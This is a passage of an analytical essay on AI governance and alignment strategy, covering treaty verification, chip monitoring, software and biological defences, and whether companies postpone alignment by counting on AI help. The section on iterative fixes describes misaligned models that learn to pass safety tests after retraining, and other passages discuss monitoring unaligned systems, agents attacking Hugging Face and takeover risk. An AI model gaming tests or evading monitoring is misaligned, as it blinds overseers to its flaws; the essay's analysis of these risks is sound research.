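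Neither government would have to trust the other, because each could check the other's compliance. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors at the factories could confirm that every new chip went to a licensed data centre. Governments would find existing chips through sales records and the enormous electricity use of large sites. The scenario estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

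The licensed data centres would either serve customers or do research. Those serving customers would keep conversations private and have slow connections between chips, which would make training extremely inefficient. In research centres, auditors from several countries would make sure that all activity was logged and published. Anyone could then see how a company had trained its models and object to a method that looked dangerous.

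Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could check rules on AI data centres within a few years with a serious effort. A state has to show that it is not training a secret model, which is much harder than showing what a known data centre is doing. Inspectors also have to see enough to be convinced without learning military or commercial secrets. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Kokotajlo expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most about 1% to the price of each new data centre.

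AI could help engineers design the devices and look for ways to cheat them, but it can do less to speed up manufacturing and installation. Suppose design takes 6 months and manufacturing and installation take another 12. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 18 months to 12.6. Making manufacturing and installation twice as fast instead would cut it to 12.

*Additional research for Plan A* says that the deal starts a year before the Automated Coder arrives and that an earlier start would be better. Once the Automated Coder exists, secret projects become much more worrying because a small number of chips can accomplish more. The group behind Plan A now forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, with the Automated Coder arriving before it. If that forecast is right, the recommended starting date has probably passed. Governments that acted now would have to begin with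 cruder checks, such as posting inspectors in each other's data centres, while engineers finished the verification devices. The group accepts that slow work on verification would make Plan A riskier and more frantic, but still prefers it to an unrestrained race.

### What MIRI's treaty would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt that could last for decades. The US and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, known as FLOP. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing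 models.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would reach the limit after

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years. Larger clusters would get there much sooner, so the draft treaty's timetable has governments look for them first:

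| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach the training limit | Deadline for finding clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This could begin sooner than Plan A's full monitoring system, because inspectors would be on site at first and engineers could develop better devices later. But the timetable starts when the treaty takes effect, and assumes governments already know where the larger clusters are. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

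The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 five years from now, and inspectors could no longer find everyone able to do it. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

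Plan A would also slow algorithmic progress, but it would make the research public. One critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement called this a serious mistake, because a published discovery could let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a discovery, each could use it without the other knowing.

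MIRI has a good argument for stopping early: once a company has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control how people use it as well as what developers train, which requires much more intrusive checks. Nate Soares, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

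### Whether an agreement would last

An agreement has to survive changes of government and unrelated disputes. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before breaking down over tensions about Ukraine, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran soon collapsed. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors estimate about a 48% chance that their agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

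If that risk were constant, it would be about 6.3% a year, and the chance of a breakdown would be about 18% over three years and 86% over thirty. Those odds support Plan A's approach of using an agreement while it lasts. But the risk could fall as governments got used to the inspections, or rise as cheaper computing made cheating easier.

The same critic argues that verification doesn't settle who gains from a deal. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington may refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Plan A's supporters answer that China is losing the race, so a tie would suit it, and that the US has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Kokotajlo thinks the two governments would have to stay in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff did during the Second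 World War. In August he put the chance of Plan A happening at 18%.

If the deal collapsed after a build-up of computing power, the world could be worse off than before. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. If going from fully automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year at the start of the deal, it would take about four months after a tenfold build-up and five weeks after a hundredfold one. Under Plan A, new data centres would therefore have kill switches that either government could use. China's new data centres would also be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival power could easily seize them, so the owners would destroy their chips before that happened. One critic doubts that Canadian voters would accept this. MIRI's treaty avoids much of the build-up, but it leaves existing chips intact,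 so a country that broke the agreement could still move quickly.

### What governments have agreed so far

MIRI suggests reaching its treaty in stages. Governments would start with joint declarations and hotlines, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits that they could verify. Most current initiatives are at the first stage.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even if countries meet that deadline, they will have a framework in late 2027 and will still need to put it into practice.

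Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement can set an example, but without the two leading countries it can't slow the race between them.

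Britain's plan has a better forum, the G20, because the US and China are both members. The government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A statement of principles could be ready that year. Verified limits on training would take longer, unless engineers had already built the means to check them.

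That engineering can start before there is a treaty. IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, laboratories for testing the hardware, and one fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that could protect models against theft by the most capable states, and concludes that companies can build them now with proven technology. Construction takes time, but a company that started early could have better security whether or not governments reached a deal.

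### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Software security has the best figures of any defence. AI has made finding flaws much faster. By mid-November, the public record for 2026 contained more than 100,000 flaws, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but defenders can't be sure in advance which ones.

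Repairs have not kept up with the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic publishes a ledger of software flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4% have been fixed, though the true share may be higher if some entries are out of date.

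AI can write a fix too, but someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and that the fix doesn't break anything else. Then every user has to install it. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, as the Firefox case showed. Using more AI at the start of this process can just leave maintainers with a longer queue.

Proofs could remove many flaws at once. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. Experts used to need years for such work, and the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. But a proof covers only the property it states. One set of the new proofs shows only that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size.

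In six months, developers could probably secure many of the most widely used software libraries. Installing the improved versions in hospitals, factories and power stations will take longer, and some old equipment can't be updated.

### Protection against engineered disease

Designing a vaccine is already quicker than testing it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after trials. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the roughly eleven-month process by no more than two days.

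Drugs usually take much longer. Amodei says a candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He wants regulators to set standards now for replacing some experiments with AI analysis, such as predicting whether a drug is toxic or choosing which doses to test. This could shorten trials considerably. But researchers would still have to test a new drug or vaccine in people to see whether it protects them, and factories would still have to make enough doses.

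Detection can improve sooner. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and AI can help them look for unfamiliar pathogens. Laboratories that already have the machines and staff could expand this work within months. Other places would need to buy equipment, train people and arrange regular samples, so a network covering many countries is more realistic in three years than in six months.

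An early warning is most useful if people already have some protection. Masks and air filters work against many airborne diseases, so governments can stockpile them now, before they know which pathogen they will face. Factory capacity also limits how quickly they can do this. If a country wants 20 million reusable respirators for essential workers and its factories make a million a month, the order will take 20 months. Starting a year earlier would help far more than slightly improving the respirator's design.

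Even good preparation may not be enough. Amodei thinks that severe biological attacks could be much harder to manage than cyberattacks because the attacker has a strong advantage. Plan A also treats prevention as preferable, and partly for this reason it recommends against releasing the weights of frontier models, advice that a company can follow immediately.

### The dangers of state control

Measures strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also help a government oppress people. MIRI's researchers concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. The treaty also allows military strikes against a country building superintelligence if diplomacy and sanctions fail, so a mistaken accusation could start a war.

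They reply that the current path is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they write, as few as one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of some nuclear research. Narrow legal powers, shared international control and public reporting could limit abuse.

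Plan A relies more on openness. If everyone can see what each company is doing, it is easier to catch a regulator that punishes a company it dislikes while ignoring the same conduct elsewhere. Spreading advanced AI across several countries also makes it harder for one government to seize all of it.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* distinguishes the harm a rule does directly from the harm done in enforcing it. Banning cocaine, for example, led to police raids and drug cartels. The direct harm from Plan A's chip rules might be a price rise of a few per cent. The cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, so a 3% rise would be offset in about a month.

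Enforcement is the more serious worry, and how intrusive it is depends on what governments have to monitor. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres need not affect most people's lives. Interviewing researchers and tracking where they work is more intrusive. If better algorithms eventually made home computers dangerous, governments would have to choose between monitoring homes and giving up on the limit. MIRI's researchers doubt that monitoring consumer computers would work and say it would also be wrong. This is one reason they favour restricting research now.

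The comparison with a private monopoly also assumes that the agreement holds. If it collapsed after five years, governments might keep their new powers over chips and researchers while the race to superintelligence resumed. Laws that expire unless legislators renew them would reduce that danger, but each renewal vote would be another chance for the agreement to fail.

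## Whether relying on the window encourages postponing alignment

People who expect AI to do most of the alignment research later may do less of it now. If the window turns out to be shorter than they expected, or the AI less helpful, they can't get the lost time back.

### The charge

Connor Leahy and colleagues made this charge in 2024 against iterative alignment, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, they wrote that the approach "never pays the cost of alignment". In their view, it assumes that the problem gets solved at some point, but nobody explains how, beyond saying that unaligned AIs will help. They also think its steps are in the wrong order, because people would need alignment before they could safely use that help.

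That last point is a version of the view that there is no window. Even if there is one, relying on it can encourage postponement, because each year a company can leave the hard part to next year's models. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* is more favorable to the approach. It describes the companies' plan as using barely aligned AIs for alignment research in "crunchtime", and says this might work and is the closest thing to a plausible plan. It still calls it "embarrassing" that nobody has a better one.

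Carlsmith supports using AI for safety work but lists several ways the idea could do harm. Companies could use it as an excuse to build dangerous systems. It could make people complacent about how much work humans still have to do, or distract them from slowing AI development. Even if the AIs behave well, people who delegate to them may come to understand less and rely on them more.

Relying on the window can serve as cover only for a company that already wants to race, but it can also make sincere people complacent. One alignment researcher who had presented a plan of this kind in a talk later regretted sounding so relaxed about it. The researcher put the chance of an AI takeover under such a plan at 10–20% and called that unacceptable. That figure had come to feel low because the researcher's earlier estimate was much higher, and many of the people they argued with gave even higher ones.

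Some people have become more optimistic, possibly for good reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a researcher who left the field because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Moving on to other problems is sensible if they are right, but otherwise the field is losing people shortly before it needs them most.

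### Fixing the failures people can see

Critics also worry that a company that keeps fixing small failures will remove the warnings of a large one. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that humanity probably survives if this method works for alignment, and that the danger lies in cases where it fails, for instance because training removes the visible problems and leaves the hidden ones.

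An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Out of 100 models, 20 are misaligned, and a test catches 18 of them. The company retrains those 18 until they pass. The retraining fixes nine of them but only teaches the other nine to pass the test. The company now has 11 misaligned models instead of 20, but its test can't detect any of them. If it had discarded the 18 models, it would have had only 2 misaligned ones left.

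In 2025 Anthropic described Bumpers, a trial-and-error approach to aligning early advanced systems, and acknowledged this problem. Repeatedly relying on the same tests creates pressure that undermines them. The approach also largely gives up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence in a model's safety, but it may work without any deep theoretical breakthrough.

Visible failures can change minds. Amodei says the attack on Hugging Face and the faster pace of AI progress convinced him that AI companies must slow down. He would have had less reason to speak up if OpenAI's safeguards had stopped the agents within minutes and nobody outside had heard about it. This doesn't justify weaker safeguards, because a company can publish the attempts it stops, so that people learn from them without anyone getting hurt.

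### The case for waiting

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have given researchers little to study, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Carlsmith also worries about starting some work too early. A team might spend a year building a research tool that the next model could build in a week.

This is a good argument about experiments on models, but much other work takes time however good the models are. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, writes in *The Checklist* (2024) that getting an evaluation right takes many iterations. He wants developers to start piloting tests for the next level of danger early, even though the tests will seem premature. Suppose each round of designing a test, running it and correcting its faults takes two months, and a test needs eight rounds. Evaluators who start when a six-month window opens will finish only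 three rounds before it closes. AI could speed this up, but then the evaluators would be relying on a possibly unaligned AI to help design the tests it will be given.

Theory is easy to postpone for a different reason. Anthropic's Bumpers approach treats alignment theory as intractable in the short term, which is a reasonable view for someone who expects powerful AI soon. But if people make the same judgement every year, nobody starts a five-year project, even though one rejected as too slow in 2021 would be finishing now.

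*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* questions what waiting would achieve. It argues that safety will come from many layers of defence and a lot of work on infrastructure, before and after companies deploy their systems, rather than from one brilliant idea discovered by an AI scientist. It also expects no gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents, in which case AI's help with safety would arrive at the same time as the problems.

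*How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the field has done 10% to 20% of the necessary work and is not on track to finish in time. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining extra time. The estimate is rough, but the recommendation holds over a wide range of estimates. Even if half the work were done, it would be hard to justify leaving the other half for a window of a few months.

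### A hundred researchers

A simple calculation separates the good part of the case for waiting from the bad part. Suppose 100 researchers work on alignment for the 24 months before the window opens. They do

100 × 24 = 2,400 researcher-months

of work. If the window lasts six months and AI makes them ten times as productive, the same 100 people then do

100 × 6 × 10 = 6,000 researcher-months

So the window would be worth far more than the two years before it if it were certain to open and people could trust the results of the work done in it. If there is a 70% chance that either condition fails, the window's expected value is only 30% of 6,000, or 1,800 researcher-months, which is less than the value of the early work. The two are equal when the chance of a usable window is 40%.

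Yet the researchers can work both before and during the window. They can't save the 24 months before it for later, so starting early doesn't reduce the work they can do once it opens. On average, they do 4,200 researcher-months if they work throughout, compared with 1,800 if they wait. Working throughout would get more done even if AI made them a hundred times as productive, because the early work would still be extra.

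Higher productivity later is a reason to hold back resources only if they can be stored. Money is the clearest example. If $10 million pays for 1,000 researcher-months now and 10,000 in the window, saving it yields 3,000 on average, even with a 70% chance that the window is unusable. Saving is better as long as the chance of a usable window is above 10%. A developer can also save some of its lead, and the argument for a late slowdown depends on this. Researchers' time and chip time can't be stored, although a company can sell chip time to customers and save the revenue.

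There are limits even to saving money for the window. A company can't turn $1 billion into experienced safety researchers in a week, so if it leaves a fund untouched until the window opens, it may find little to buy. It should spend some of the money early on training people and building research tools.

Early work can also make the window more valuable. If better tests raise the chance that people can trust the results from 30% to 50%, the window's average value rises from 1,800 to 3,000 researcher-months. Half of the early work could go into those tests, and this gain alone would make up for that effort.

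Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power gives some support for early commitment. Among the simple rules Gan tested, a company loses little by committing a fixed share to safety before it knows how well safety research will work. The exception is when safety research also makes AI more capable, because the research would then bring the danger sooner too.

### How the cost of safety changes

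A company may be spending enough on safety for today's models and still be postponing the larger costs. Making AIs safe probably costs little while they are about as capable as people, because they have few ways to cause a catastrophe. It probably costs the most when they are moderately superhuman, because mistakes are already disastrous and safety methods are still immature. The cost may fall again once people and AIs have worked out how to build safe systems from the start.

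Automation can raise the peak. Suppose a company that devotes 10% of its research effort to alignment is just keeping up with its progress on capabilities. AI then makes capabilities research 5.3 times as fast but alignment research only 2.7 times as fast, as in the earlier example of research that depends on human judgement. The company now has to devote about 18% of its effort to alignment to keep up. If AI sped up alignment research more than capabilities research, the necessary share would fall.

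Companies will find it hard to raise spending quickly at the peak. By then they will have promised their chips to customers, their investors will expect growth, and a rival may be weeks behind. People can prepare by agreeing on rules that would apply to every developer. They also can't postpone the cheaper work on early systems, because those systems come before the peak.

### OpenAI's superalignment team

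In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out within four years how to align AI smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's plan, which explicitly relied on the window, was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted by Carlsmith) and run it on vast amounts of computing power.

The team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026). Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, left for Anthropic and complained that OpenAI had neglected safety for years and given computing power and resources to its product teams. EA Crux Project's *AI Alignment Approaches*, an unsigned wiki page, lists the 20% of computing power as allocated, but Leike's complaint makes it doubtful that the team received anything close to that share.

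OpenAI still puts automated alignment research at the centre of its strategy. This is close to what Leahy and colleagues describe, since the plan to have AI solve the problem has lasted longer than the team that was supposed to make it work. But ten months is too short to show that the plan itself was bad.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. At that rate, 20% of 2023 spending would equal about 0.7% of 2026 spending. A promise to spend a fixed share of the company's computing power each year would have grown with the total.

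Later reorganisations are harder to interpret. A smaller mission alignment team took over in September 2024, and OpenAI dispersed the team's six members in February 2026. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, became the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, by 苗's count. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then merged safety with research under a single vice-president. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety staff would now be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases. He also said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate than ever.

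Chen could be right about the merger, because safety researchers in a separate team can write excellent papers that nobody who trains the models reads. But a vice-president responsible for both safety and training can move people from one to the other without outsiders noticing.

### Bowman's checklist for Anthropic

*The Checklist* is the best evidence that developers can plan to use AI's help without postponing alignment. Bowman divides the future into three chapters. In the first, which was underway when he wrote, AI can't yet replace people in every job that can be done remotely. In the second, AI can replace them, and developers make it "do our homework", including much of the remaining safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and a developer that hasn't solved the main problems is unlikely to recover from a serious mistake.

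Bowman places most of the work in the first chapter, before AI can do alignment research. By the end of it, he wants developers to have largely solved alignment for the first systems able to do that research, and to have built safeguards that would hold even if those systems tried to cause harm. Developers also have to protect their models from theft and prepare written cases for why the systems are safe to use. He warns that "things are likely more urgent than they appear" and that the second chapter may end abruptly.

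Bowman considers whether a company in a hurry could align only an AI research assistant, keep it in-house and have experts watch it closely. He thinks this might be enough but would put the company in a very delicate position, so he aims for methods general enough for products that anyone can use.

Bowman's checklist also gives the critics some support. Subject to safety constraints, it makes staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of the first chapter, because safety researchers need the best models to study. A company that assigns the hundred researchers to capabilities gains a lead it can use later, but its progress also pushes rivals to move faster and brings the closing point nearer. This is worthwhile only if the company later uses the lead for safety work, and it will be under great pressure not to.

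The checklist was also Bowman's own view, and he wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic.

### What companies spend on safety

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. Research led by AI used about 12%.

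Six per cent is low for a company that considers the risk grave, but it doesn't prove neglect. Some alignment research depends more on careful thought than on computing power, so safety could have a larger share of the staff than of the computing power. The figure also covers only one week, which may be unusual. Anthropic's 6% is a share of the computing power used for research, not of the company's total. It would meet the AI Futures Project's suggested starting minimum, 5% of all computing power, only if research used at least 83% of that total.

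The trend in safety's share of research computing would be more informative than its current level. You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending grows about fourfold each year. If research keeps the same share of the total, Anthropic could halve safety's share of research every year and still double the amount it spends on safety. Its safety researchers would have more computing power each year but would fall further behind the models they study.

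Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI announced this overhead in August, when it also paused some frontier training. Monitoring makes it safer to use an AI that may be unaligned, but it does little to align the next one. A company could therefore spend heavily on safety and still postpone alignment, if it spent nearly all the money on controlling unaligned systems.

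Figures for staff are harder to find. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's training delay pointed to another step in Amodei's essay, moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Both steps count against the charge, because Anthropic is making some of the sacrifice before it has the stronger model.

### How to recognise postponement

The clearest sign of postponement would be a company that says a piece of work must be finished before its models reach some level of capability, then passes that level without finishing it. Weakening the requirement just before a model reaches that level would be a similar sign, as would a steady fall in alignment research relative to capabilities research while the company's own risk estimates rise.

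Outsiders can see little of this. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous", and outsiders can't tell whether a plan without dates or tasks is behind schedule. Companies also decide for themselves what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company might count the work as safety and another as product development. Even the robust auditing that Larsen and Dean propose could be off by about 6%, as much as the whole share Anthropic reported for safety, though the two percentages may not be of the same total.

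It is harder still to tell whether the plan causes the postponement. 苗 describes University of Chicago research which found that companies in a race put speed ahead of safety. They would have reason to do this even if nobody had suggested that AI could do alignment research. The hope of AI's help might make the neglect easier to excuse without making it much worse. To find out, someone would have to compare companies that count on AI's help with similar ones that don't, but all the leading developers count on it to some extent.

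### Commitments that would counter it

A company can make postponement harder by deciding in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a weak commitment, because it depends on a belief and doesn't specify what evidence would change that belief. A stronger commitment would be not to train a model beyond a given level until outside evaluators agree that specified alignment work is finished.

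Anthropic's safety policy once came closer to this. As Bowman described it in 2024, the company would test how dangerous its models were and pause deployment or further scaling if it couldn't show it had dealt with the risk. He proposed judging such a policy by imagining that another developer adopted it and put a sceptic about AI risk in charge. A good policy would keep even that developer safe, or at least make its failure obvious. But Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure.

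Conditions set in advance can work. Voss also reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August after GPT-6 Astra received a "Critical" rating under the company's own framework, even though the pause cut off some business customers mid-task. Whether a condition works may depend on how clear it is and how soon it applies. People dispute a threshold most when a model is about to reach it, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research.

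Bowman warns that conditions can be too strict as well as too lax. An unwarranted pause costs a company a great deal and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Conditions can also be so detailed that they commit researchers to the wrong work. A company could avoid some of these problems by fixing each condition's purpose and who judges it, but letting the judges revise the tests.

A company could promise a share of each year's computing power for alignment research, not counting monitoring, and a minimum number of researchers whom it won't move to other work when a release is late. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as how it allocates computing power. The evaluators could report a broken promise within weeks, while there was still time to do the research.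 A company could still escape its promises by rewriting them, so they would be stronger if changing one required the evaluators' consent or several months' public notice.
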